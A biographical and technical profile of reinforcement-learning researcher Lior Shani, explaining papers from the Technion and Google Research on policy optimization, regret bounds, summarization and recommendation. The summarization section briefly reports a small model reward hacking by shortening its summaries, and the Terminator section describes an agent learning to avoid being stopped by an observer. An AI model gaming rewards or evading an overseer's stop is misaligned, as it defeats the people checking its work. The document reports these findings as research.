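# Lior Shani: from reinforcement learning theory at the Technion to Google Research

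## Lior Shani's career in outline, and the ideas behind the research

Lior Shani researches reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards or costs that follow its actions. Shani earned a doctorate at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa, and works at Google Research. Most of Shani's early papers are mathematical, and several concern the conditions under which popular learning methods reach the best possible behaviour. Much of the later work applies reinforcement learning to language models, the systems behind chatbots.

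### The dated record

Shani's publications in reinforcement learning begin in December 2018 with *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018), which is about agents that take some of their actions at random. All three researchers listed the Technion's Department of Electrical Engineering as their affiliation. Shani and Yonathan Efroni, then a fellow student, contributed equally to that paper and to *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, in which Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2020) proved that a widely used training method converges. Two Technion papers with outside collaborators followed. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), including co-authors at Microsoft Research and Google Research, turned the theory into a practical algorithm. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) is about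 learning from an expert's example. The latest paper to list Shani under the Technion, *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022), appeared in May 2022 and concerns agents that an outside observer may stop mid-task.

Lior Shani received a doctorate from the Technion in 2023, according to the university's list of *PhD and MSc Theses*. Shie Mannor, a professor of electrical engineering, supervised the thesis, "Reinforcement Learning by Policy Optimization". Mannor's lab page lists Shani among the PhD students, with research interests in optimization algorithms, efficient exploration and regularization.

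Shani moved to Google between May 2022 and June 2023, probably by February 2023. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023), from that February, lists only two affiliations for Shani and four co-authors, Google Research and the French institute CREST-ENSAE, where Nadav Merlis worked. The first explicit evidence is from June 2023, when *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) listed Shani under Google Research with a company e-mail address. The degree and the move therefore came close together, and their order is uncertain. Google Research's list of Shani's papers, *Lior Shani*, runs to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

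A physicist in Israel is also named Lior Shani. Bar-Ilan University's page *Dr. Lior Shani* describes this researcher's work in superconductivity, magnetism and nanotechnology. Citation sites confuse the two, so a citation total listed under the name alone may include both people's work.

Shani has no known interviews, talks or posts on AI risk or governance. Shani's post on the blog of Mannor's lab, *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, explains the 2018 paper of the same title and covers only its technical subject.

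### Papers and collaborators

Lior Shani's page on dblp, an open computer science bibliography, lists 14 papers up to July 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. The table leaves out one of them, an early preprint on a different kind of machine learning, and adds the 2026 conference paper. ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI are general conferences on machine learning and AI, and ACL is the main conference on computational linguistics.

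| Year and venue | Paper | Main co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, ICML | *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* | Efroni, Mannor |
| 2020, AAAI | *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization* | Efroni, Mannor |
| 2020, ICML | *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* | Efroni, Rosenberg, Mannor |
| 2022, AAAI | *Online Apprenticeship Learning* | Zahavy, Mannor |
| 2022, ICLR | *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* | Tomar, Efroni, Ghavamzadeh |
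| 2022, NeurIPS | *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* | Tennenholtz, Merlis, Mannor |
| 2023, ICML | *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* | Tennenholtz, Merlis, Boutilier |
| 2023, ACL | *Factually Consistent Summarization* | Roit, Ferret, Szpektor |
| 2024, ICLR | *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* | Tennenholtz, Chow, Boutilier |
| 2024, NeurIPS | *Embedding-Aligned Language Models* | Tennenholtz, Chow, Boutilier |
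| 2024, NeurIPS | *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* | Rosenberg, Cassel, Szpektor, Munos |
| 2024, preprint | *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* | Richemond, Munos, Piot |
| 2025, preprint | *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* | Wan, Jaques |
| 2026, ICML | *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action-Spaces* | Ma, Tennenholtz, Mannor |

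Mannor is Shani's most frequent co-author, with six of the 14 papers in dblp. Efroni and Guy Tennenholtz have four each, and Craig Boutilier of Google Research has three. Several others have two each, including Aviv Rosenberg, Idan Szpektor, Avinatan Hassidim, Rémi Munos and Bilal Piot. On the 2024 NeurIPS paper about conversations, Munos and Piot were affiliated with Google DeepMind, a separate part of the company from Google Research. The 2026 paper adds one to Mannor's and Tennenholtz's totals.

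Shani's ties to the Technion circle continued after he left. Tennenholtz and Merlis were also doctoral students of Mannor's, and Asaf Cassel, a co-author of the 2024 conversation paper, had earned a master's degree in the same lab.

### States, policies and values

Researchers in the field usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps counts as about 0.35 now. Some of Shani's papers use episodes of fixed length instead of discounting, and some use costs instead of rewards. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and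 Shani and colleagues used costs in the 2020 paper to match the conventions of optimization theory.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is often false where people are involved. For example, a passenger's patience with a self-driving car may depend on every mistake it has made so far. Tennenholtz and colleagues designed their 2022 model for such cases.

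A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Roit and colleagues treat the source document and the text written so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, so a language model's probabilities for the next token are its policy.

The value of a policy in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with value 0, while another gives no immediate reward but is equally likely to lead to a state with value 2 or one with value 0. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 0.5 and 0.9, so the second action is better although its immediate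 reward is lower.

An agent that is given all the probabilities and rewards can compute the best policy without acting. Usually it has to estimate Q-values from experience, which means trying some actions that turn out badly. Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with using the best policy from the start. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, typically in proportion to √K. Ignoring constants, that means a total loss of 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

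### Small steps and mirror descent

The obvious way to use Q-values is to switch, in every state, to the action with the highest one. This never makes a policy worse if the values are exact, but it can if they are estimated from limited data, because a small error in one value can completely change the agent's behaviour. Policy optimization, the family of methods in the title of Shani's thesis, changes the policy gradually instead. In their 2021 paper on apprenticeship, Shani and colleagues trace the analysis of such gradual updates back to work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002.

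Changing a policy gradually requires a measure of distance between policies, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Moving from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.27 gives a KL divergence of about 0.11, while moving to complete certainty gives about 0.69. The measure is not symmetric, so going back from 0.73 and 0.27 to equal probabilities gives 0.12. It is infinite if the new policy gives a positive probability to an action that had zero probability under the old one.

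Mirror descent comes from convex optimization, the study of bowl-shaped functions, which have no false low points. At each step the method replaces the function with a straight-line approximation at the current point, which is easy to optimize, and adds a penalty for moving away, because the approximation holds only nearby. In the version for reinforcement learning, the Q-function supplies the linear part and the KL divergence supplies the penalty. In each state, the new policy is the one that maximizes

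expected Q-value − (1/t) × KL divergence from the old policy,

where t is the step size. A large t makes the penalty light and the steps long. Tomar and colleagues write the first term with the advantage, the Q-value minus the policy's average value in that state. Subtracting the same number from every action leaves the resulting policy unchanged.

This maximization problem has an exact solution. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, which determines the ratio of new to old probability for every action. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by exp(t × Q), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

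Take one state with two actions, each at probability 0.5, with Q-values 1 and 0 and a step size of 1. The first probability is multiplied by exp(1), about 2.72, and the second by exp(0), which is 1. Rescaling 1.36 and 0.5 gives 0.73 and 0.27. The objective confirms that this is the right compromise:

| New probabilities | Expected Q-value | KL penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (no change) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
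| 0.73 and 0.27 (mirror descent) | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 0 (switch completely) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

If the Q-values stay the same, a second step gives 0.88 and 0.12, and a third gives 0.95 and 0.05. The policy approaches certainty without ever reaching it, so it can recover when the estimates are wrong. For example, if new data reverse the Q-values to 0 and 1 after the first step, the same rule restores exactly 0.5 and 0.5. An agent that had dropped the second action altogether would have collected no more data about it, and multiplying a probability of zero could not have raised it.

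The choice of distance matters. Shani and colleagues also analysed a version of mirror descent that uses squared straight-line distance. Each update is then an ordinary gradient step, followed by a correction that makes the result a valid set of probabilities. In the two-action example, with the same step size, this version moves the probabilities to 1 and 0 immediately.

In a full MDP, the Q-values depend on what the agent will do later, so every change of policy alters them, and the algorithm has to estimate them again before each step. The value of a policy is also not a convex function of its probabilities, so the standard guarantees for mirror descent do not automatically apply. Matthieu Geist, Bruno Scherrer and Olivier Pietquin in 2019, and Shani, Efroni and Mannor in the paper on trust regions, showed that mirror descent can still reach the best policy.

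Researchers training language models often add a second KL penalty, which measures the policy's distance from a fixed starting model, the reference policy, throughout training. The penalty in mirror descent measures distance from the current policy, so it limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can move over many steps. The second penalty changes which policy is best. In the example, if the reference is 0.5 and 0.5 and this penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy is 0.73 and 0.27, and further training doesn't change it. Halving the weight moves the best policy to 0.88 and 0.12. Roit and colleagues used this kind of penalty to keep a summarizing model from forgetting how to summarize while they trained it to be more accurate.

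## Doctoral research at the Technion, 2018 to 2023

Between December 2018 and February 2020, Lior Shani, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor released three papers with mathematical guarantees for types of algorithms that practitioners already used. One is about agents that sometimes act at random, and the other two are about policy optimization. In three more papers, Shani and other collaborators applied the same tools to neural networks, to learning from an expert, and to agents that an observer can stop.

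### Planning for random actions

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover a better one. The simplest remedy, ε-greedy exploration, is to take a random action with a small fixed probability. In tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints, the usual equivalent is to add random noise to each action. Many algorithms that explore this way still try to learn the policy that would be best without any randomness.

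In cliff walking, a textbook example, an agent has to cross a grid, and the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Suppose the agent can move in four directions and picks one at random 30% of the time. It then has a 7.5% chance of falling at each step along the edge, and a 54% chance over ten steps. A longer route away from the edge is better for this agent.

In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani and colleagues looked for the best policy for an agent that sometimes acts at random. They defined a second MDP, the surrogate, which treats the random actions as part of the environment. If α is the probability of a random action, the reward for choosing an action in the surrogate is (1 − α) times its original reward plus α times the average reward of a random action. The transition probabilities follow the same formula. A policy's value in the surrogate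 equals its value in the original task with the random actions mixed in, so any method that solves ordinary MDPs can find the best policy by solving the surrogate.

One way to implement the idea takes almost no work. A learning program normally records the action the agent carried out. In the surrogate version, it records the action the agent chose, even if a random one replaced it. A choice that often ends in a fall then gets a low value, whether or not the choice itself caused the fall.

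The authors also bounded what an agent can lose by planning this way. If the learned values are wrong by at most δ, the agent's performance falls short of the best possible value by at most

αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ),

where L is the most that the agent can lose by acting at random once and perfectly afterwards. The first term is the bias from acting at random, and it grows with α. The second is the sensitivity to mistakes, which shrinks as α grows, because random actions do not depend on the faulty estimates. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 9 if the agent never acts at random. With α = 0.1 it falls to 8.3 if L is 0.2, but rises to 13.1 if L is 5, as it might be near a cliff.

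Exploring less in dangerous places therefore helps. Shani and his co-authors tested this in a maze whose two halves meet at a narrow passage. For an agent that acts at random 30% of the time, the best policy is to stay in the first half. Lowering that rate to 10% around the passage improved the results of the new algorithms but did not help the standard one.

After training, the agent can act at random less often. Shani and his coauthors proved that, with ε-greedy exploration, the policy that is best at the rate of random actions used in training never performs worse when that rate is lowered. The guarantee does not extend to noise added to continuous actions.

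In the experiments, Shani and his co-authors changed only the update rules of two standard algorithms, DDQN for Atari video games and DDPG for simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics program. They chose Atari games in which one wrong action can end an episode. The table gives average scores after training.

| Task | Standard algorithm | Surrogate version |
|---|---|---|
| Riverraid (Atari) | 9,049 | 12,846 |
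| Frostbite (Atari) | 1,720 | 2,686 |
| Qbert (Atari) | 15,627 | 16,082 |
| Fishing Derby (Atari) | −37 | −3 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 402 | 392 |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 2,729 | 4,579 |
| Walker (MuJoCo) | 3,031 | 3,501 |
| Humanoid (MuJoCo) | 1,688 | 2,154 |
| Ant (MuJoCo) | 1,611 | 1,754 |
| Inverted Pendulum (MuJoCo) | 999 | 1,000 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 3,099 | 3,037 |

The gains on Riverraid, Frostbite and HalfCheetah are well outside the margins of error, while most of the other differences are not. During training, when the agents acted at random more often, the surrogate version had the higher average on all eleven tasks. Shani and his coauthors did not prove that the surrogate problem is easier to solve than the original.

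### TRPO as mirror descent

John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015. At each step, TRPO searches for the policy with the largest estimated improvement among those within a fixed KL divergence of the current policy. Schulman and colleagues described two versions. One had a proof that every step improves the policy, but seemed impossible to run on sampled data. The other, which became popular, weights the KL divergence in each state by how often the current policy visits that state. They presented this version as a heuristic approximation, without a convergence guarantee.

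In *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Shani and colleagues showed that this weighting turns TRPO into mirror descent for MDPs. A change of policy in one state matters in proportion to how often the agent visits the state, so the linear estimate of the total gain already contains the visit frequencies. If the penalty has the same weights, the quantity to maximize is the sum, over all states, of

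visit frequency × (expected Q-value − (1/t) × KL divergence).

Each bracket depends only on the action probabilities in one state, so the algorithm can maximize each one separately. The frequency in front multiplies the whole bracket, so it does not affect which probabilities are best. This gives one small update per state, the usual mirror descent step. Without the weights on the penalty, the step in a state with 90% of the visits would be nine times as large as in a state with 10%. The updates would also differ between starting states, because the frequencies depend on where an episode starts.

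With exact Q-values, Shani and his coauthors proved that the gap between the policy's value and the best value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of updates. The rate improves to 1/N with regularization, here a term added to the cost that favours less certain policies. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many updates at the slower rate and twice as many at the faster one. They believed this was the first proof that regularization speeds up reinforcement learning. But the added term, like a penalty for leaving a reference policy, changes which policy is best. Weaker regularization distorts the task less but also weakens the guarantee.

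Shani and his coauthors proved similar rates for sampled data, but the error stops shrinking at a level that depends on the accuracy of the samples. The proof also assumes that training episodes can start from a spread of states that covers everywhere the best policy goes. For a final error proportional to ε, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, or 1/ε³ with regularization. Conservative policy iteration, the older method behind Schulman's first version, also needs a number proportional to 1/ε⁴, but that number grows faster as the discount factor approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, conservative policy iteration needs 10,000 times as many samples, ignoring constants.

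The algorithm in the proofs differs from the TRPO used in practice. It uses a penalty instead of a hard limit, and it measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Shani and his coauthors considered both differences minor.

They left open whether convergence could be "linear", meaning that every update shrinks the gap by a constant factor. Guanghui Lan proved in 2023 that policy mirror descent methods can converge this way, with or without strong regularization. If each update halves the gap, ten updates reduce it about a thousandfold, while a rate of 1/√N requires about a million updates for the same reduction.

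### Bandit feedback and regret

The TRPO proof for sampled data avoids the problem of exploration by assuming that training starts from a good spread of states. *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Efroni, Shani and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. Aviv Rosenberg of Tel Aviv University joined the three Technion authors, and a coin toss decided the order of Efroni's and Shani's names. In their setting, every episode starts in the same state and the transition probabilities are unknown. The agent receives only bandit feedback, meaning that it observes only the costs of the actions it takes. Earlier work had assumed that the agent observes the cost of every action in every state after each episode.

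To make the agent explore, the algorithm subtracts an exploration bonus from the estimated cost of each action in each state. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Ignoring constants, it is 0.5 after four tries and 0.1 after a hundred. Actions with little data therefore have low estimated costs, and the agent tries them until more data raises those estimates. After each episode, the algorithm computes Q-values from the bonuses and all the data so far, then applies the mirror descent update in every state.

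If the costs are random but their averages stay fixed, the regret after K episodes is at most about H²S√(AK), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. The growth with √K comes partly from the choice of step size. One part of the proof bounds the regret by

H log A / t + tH³K / 2.

Very small steps make the first term large because the policy changes too slowly, while very large steps make the second term large. The best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√K, which makes both terms proportional to √K. No algorithm can guarantee regret below about H^1.5 √(SAK), so the result is within a factor of √(SH) of the best possible.

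Shani and his coauthors also studied adversarial costs, which can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Regret is then the agent's total cost minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Past averages may not predict current costs, so the algorithm divides each cost it sees by the estimated probability of seeing it. For example, a cost of 0.5 that the agent had a 10% chance of seeing counts as 5 if the agent sees it and as 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. These estimates vary widely, so the algorithm adds a small constant to the divisor to reduce the variation. The regret bound grows as K^(2/3). At a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000, so the guarantee is about ten times weaker than for random costs.

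Another approach had already achieved a √K bound for adversarial costs. It optimizes how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, which requires solving a large optimization problem in every episode. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that problem has 2 million variables, while policy optimization needs 2,000 small updates with an exact formula. Efroni and colleagues asked whether policy optimization's weaker bound was a real drawback of the method or only a gap in the analysis.

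Luo, Wei and Lee (2021) closed this gap with a better algorithm. In *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, they proved a regret bound that grows as √K. The agent's estimates are poor in states it rarely visits, which is a problem when the best policy visits those states often. A bonus for reaching them helps, but it introduces errors of its own. Luo and colleagues therefore multiplied the bonuses from later steps by 1 + 1/H for each step they lie in the future, which is enough to cancel the new errors. Over a whole episode this multiplies a bonus by less than 3, so the extra exploration adds only a constant factor to the regret.

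Their bound is still larger than the rival approach's by a factor of H. According to *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025), it was the best known for policy optimization with ordinary bandit feedback as of February 2025. Lancewicki and Mansour matched it for an agent that sees only the total cost of each episode, as when a person rates a whole dialogue with a language model. Their algorithm replaces the Q-value with the expected cost of the entire episode, including the steps before the current one. Those earlier steps add the same amount for every action, so they do not change how the actions compare.

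The main limit of Shani's proofs is that they concern tabular problems, which are small enough for an algorithm to keep a separate entry for every state and action. Even there the guarantees can be weak. For a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the bound for random costs, ignoring constants, is lower than the largest possible regret only after about 4 million episodes. That number grows with the square of the number of states, and video games and text have far too many states to list. Luo and colleagues also covered larger problems in which a few known features determine the Q-values, but without a simulator their bound grows as K^(14/15), which is about 400,000 at a million episodes.

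### Neural networks, experts and observers

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* applied the method to deep neural networks and tested it with experiments rather than proofs. Changing a network's behaviour in one state also changes it in others, so the exact update for each state can no longer be computed. Tomar and colleagues approximated it with ten gradient steps on the same objective. They needed more than one step because the KL penalty has zero slope at the current policy, so a single step would ignore it. On six simulated-robot tasks, their algorithm, MDPO, had a higher average score than TRPO on five and a higher score than PPO, a popular simpler relative of TRPO, on all six. On the Walker2d task, MDPO scored 4,834, TRPO 4,473 and PPO 1,490. TRPO scored higher than MDPO on Humanoid, by 4,414 to 3,234. A second version of MDPO, which reuses old data, performed about as well as soft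 actor-critic (SAC), a leading algorithm of that kind, though SAC scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah, by 11,928 to 11,823. Tomar and colleagues concluded that TRPO's hard limit on each step is unnecessary for good performance. Other researchers have since extended MDPO, for example to tasks with safety-style constraints in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Shani returned to mirror descent at Google.

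*Online Apprenticeship Learning* addresses tasks whose costs are hard to specify, such as driving well. The agent sees examples of an expert's behaviour and tries to match the expert's performance under every cost function in a given set. Shani and colleagues treated this as a game in which one mirror descent algorithm improves the policy while another searches for the costs under which the agent does worst relative to the expert. The regret bound has one term proportional to √K and another proportional to K/√N, where K is the number of episodes and N is the number of expert examples. With few examples the second term dominates, because they give only a rough estimate of the expert's behaviour. In tests with ten examples per task, the method did at least as well as GAIL, an established method that trains a network to distinguish the agent from the expert. Linear cost functions worked almost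 as well as neural networks.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, each action adds a hidden cost, and the chance that an outside observer stops the agent rises with the total. Tennenholtz and colleagues showed that the agent can learn these costs from when the observer does and doesn't stop it, and they proved a regret bound that grows as √K. They tested a neural-network version in a driving game in which the agent did not know that the simulated passenger disliked collecting coins. It scored 8.7, against 5.9 for the best standard method. In another test, they trained a model of the observer on 512 stops made by five people, and the agent scored 8.3, against 7.4. The agent earns more if it avoids being stopped, but in this model it cannot disable the observer, so it must behave in ways the observer tolerates. The authors warned that an agent could learn the wrong preferences, or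 that people could deliberately mislead it.

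## Research at Google on summarization, recommendation and reasoning, 2023 to 2026

At Google, Lior Shani moved from proofs about small problems to experiments with neural networks, mostly language models. Only one of six papers from 2023 to 2026 proves regret bounds. The other five are about training models to write accurate summaries, describe films, choose many actions at once or reason while reading. Shani worked mainly with two groups at Google Research, one around Idan Szpektor and one around Guy Tennenholtz and Craig Boutilier.

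### Rewarding summaries that the article supports

Language models often add details to a summary that the source does not contain. In an example from Roit and colleagues, a news article mentioned a recent fall in a company's earnings and a warning from the year before. A model summarized this as a fall in operating profits for the second year in a row.

One text entails another if a reader of the first can conclude that the second is true. The article about earnings entails "profits fell" but not "profits fell for the second year in a row". Researchers have trained models on large public datasets to make this judgment, and Roit and colleagues used one to supply the reward. The summarizing model writes a complete summary, the entailment model estimates the probability that the article supports it, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of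 about −0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.3. This method needs no human ratings or reference summaries.

With the entailment reward alone, a model could score well by copying a sentence from the article or by writing almost nothing. Shani and his coauthors therefore added a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a model that had already learned to summarize from examples. In the total reward, the penalty has weight α and the entailment score has weight 1 − α. They compared their algorithm to the regularized methods in Shani's Technion papers.

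The main tests used XSum, a collection of 200,000 BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary. Earlier research had found that the rest of the article supports only about 20% of these sentences, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported facts. The table shows results for a model with 11 billion parameters. For each method, three people judged each of 100 summaries. The version with the heavier penalty also chose its words less randomly.

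| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Lighter penalty (α = 0.1) | Heavier penalty (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Fully supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Captures the main idea, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
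| Share of tokens that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

Reinforcement learning with the entailment model worked better than the simpler approach of using the model to remove unsupported summaries from the training data. People judged only 31.3% of the summaries produced by the simpler approach fully supported.

Human raters were much stricter than the entailment model, partly because they were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation, but the entailment model also missed real errors. Most raters found unsupported material in 39 of the 100 summaries from the lightly penalized model. In 28 of these, it was a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called a man an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The entailment model accepted most of these additions, and training with it as the reward cannot remove errors it does not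 detect.

Under the lighter penalty, the summaries became about a fifth shorter and took more of their words from the article. They did not copy long passages. A measure of the length of copied runs rose from 0.79 to 0.98, compared with 1.42 for FactPegasus, a competing method. The researchers also examined 60 cases from the more heavily penalized model in which the entailment verdict changed during training. In 27 of them, the new summary left out a detail. For example, one summary still said that two people had been arrested but dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13, it used a broader description, such as "returned to Earth" for astronauts who had "landed in Florida". Part of the improvement therefore came from giving less detail, though people found the main idea more often in the shorter summaries.

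Under the same settings as the larger models, the smallest model (220 million parameters) learned to write summaries half as long as the originals. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

Shani and his co-authors tested their method on a set of Reddit posts against a model that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences between summaries. The entailment model classified 99.4% of the new method's summaries as supported, against 94.6% of the older model's. This measure favours the new method, which was trained with the entailment model's feedback, but the new method also scored slightly higher, 77.6 to 74.2, on a separate test based on questions and answers.

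Shani is third of the 19 authors and one of three who contributed equally. His co-authors include Avinatan Hassidim and Szpektor, who is listed last. Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin, who like Shani had worked on the theory of mirror descent, are also co-authors.

### Recommending and describing films

A recommendation can change how the user responds to the next one. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, on which Shani is the third of five authors, extends the Technion model of an observer who may stop the agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues give each user several possible contexts, such as moods or levels of trust. Every interaction adds a hidden amount to each context's score, and contexts with higher scores are more likely to come next. Older interactions count for less. With a history discount of 0.99, an interaction from 100 steps ago has about 37% of its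 original weight.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so an agent cannot learn about each one separately. In this model the agent needs only the current scores, and Shani and his co-authors proved a regret bound that grows as √K. Their first algorithm was too slow to run because it had to search every set of scores consistent with the data for the most favourable one. They then showed that in the best set, contexts with Q-values above some threshold get their highest plausible scores and the others get their lowest. With 20 scores, this leaves 20 combinations to check instead of about a million. The faster algorithm has a weaker bound, but it still grows as √K.

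Shani and his coauthors turned these ideas into DCZero, a neural-network program based on the planning algorithm MuZero. They tested it on simulated users built from MovieLens, a public collection of 25 million film ratings. Some users wanted more of what they had just enjoyed, while others wanted something new. DCZero earned more reward than MuZero with both kinds of user, and its lead grew as past events had more influence on the user. A version of MuZero that could see the last 30 observations beat DCZero only when that influence faded almost immediately. The simulated users followed the same model that DCZero assumes, so the test does not show how well it would work with real people.

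The next two papers on films use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent films or users. A recommendation system can learn these numbers from ratings. It then predicts a user's rating of a film by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adding the results. For example, if a user has the numbers (2, 1) and a film has (1.5, 1), the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Embeddings are useful for prediction but hard for people to interpret.

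In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, ELM, to describe embeddings in words. Shani is fifth of the nine authors. ELM includes a small added network that converts an embedding into the same form as the language model's token inputs. A larger model wrote reviews, summaries and comparisons of films from their titles, and ELM learned to produce the same texts from the films' embeddings alone. The researchers first trained only the small network, then the whole model, and found that training did not converge without the first stage.

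ELM learned 24 tasks about films and one about users. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated its film summaries 0.87 for consistency with the plot, but rated its accounts of what two films had in common only 0.37. The film embeddings came from plot descriptions and reviews, so they already contained much of the information ELM had to express, while the user embeddings came only from ratings. ELM could also describe films that do not exist, such as one halfway between *Forrest Gump* and another film. Its descriptions matched the halfway embeddings better than descriptions by GPT-4 and PaLM 2-L, which worked from text alone.

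In *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to invent films that a particular user might like. Shani is fourth of the six authors. Their agent, EAGLE, is a small language model that gives editing instructions to a much larger one, Gemini Ultra, which stays fixed. The state is the description of a film, the action is an instruction such as a change to the plot, and Gemini Ultra rewrites the description to produce the next state. After five edits, another small model converts the result into an embedding. The reward is the user's predicted rating plus a bonus for distance from the three most similar existing films.

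The agent starts from a reference policy that imitates suggested edits. The researchers had Gemini Ultra propose 100 edits per film, then selected ten whose effects pointed in varied directions in embedding space. Imitating these ten helped the agent explore and led to better results than imitating all 100 or only those with the best immediate effect.

In blind comparisons by 124 raters, 76% preferred EAGLE's version to the original film for a user described to them, and 74% preferred it for themselves. The reference policy's versions were preferred by 51% and 67%, respectively, and those of ELM, which searched for a promising embedding and then described it, by 31% and 37%. Without edits that Gemini Ultra had tailored to the user, EAGLE's 76% fell to 54%. EAGLE raised the predicted value of poorly rated films by about 30% but lowered that of highly rated ones by about 5%, so the paper suggested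 keeping the original whenever it scores higher.

### Choosing many actions at once

Some tasks require an agent to make several choices together, such as the moves of every player on a football team. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so with 10 options per choice, there are 10,000 combinations of four choices and 10 million billion of sixteen. A network that gives a separate Q-value to every combination soon becomes too large. Making each choice independently is easy, but two players may then run for the same ball. Making the choices one after another allows coordination, but it is slow and imposes an order that the task may not have.

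*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model as the policy. The model starts with every choice blank and fills them in over several rounds, basing each round on the choices already made. It learns by reconstructing combinations with some parts hidden.

Mirror descent determines which combinations the model should imitate. The ideal new policy comes from the same update as in the Technion work, with a step size of 1/λ, so a smaller λ allows larger steps. The agent cannot calculate this policy for every combination, so it samples some from its current policy and gives the better ones more weight in training. If three samples have advantages (values relative to the policy's average) of 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when λ = 1. When λ = 0.5, the best sample's weight rises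 to 0.87.

This version minimizes the forward KL divergence, which measures the distance from the ideal policy to the model, and it can reuse old data. A second version minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is equivalent to the original mirror descent objective. It treats each round of filling in blanks as an action and limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model that writes DNA sequences of 200 letters, using the forward version. The reward was another model's prediction of gene activity, not a laboratory measurement. Their method achieved higher rewards than the alternatives, and its sequences were the most similar to natural DNA. It trained in 97 minutes and used 10.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 268 minutes and 66.4 gigabytes for DRAKES, a strong earlier method.

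Choosing four moves at a time, the agent outperformed the best competing method in 36 of 56 Atari games. Its results in five simplified games were very uneven. It scored about 20,600 in Breakout, against 316 for the best alternative, but only 52 in Asterix, where a standard algorithm scored 284. With a fixed computing budget, choosing more than four moves at once made the results worse. With larger networks and more data, the method also worked with eight and sixteen moves.

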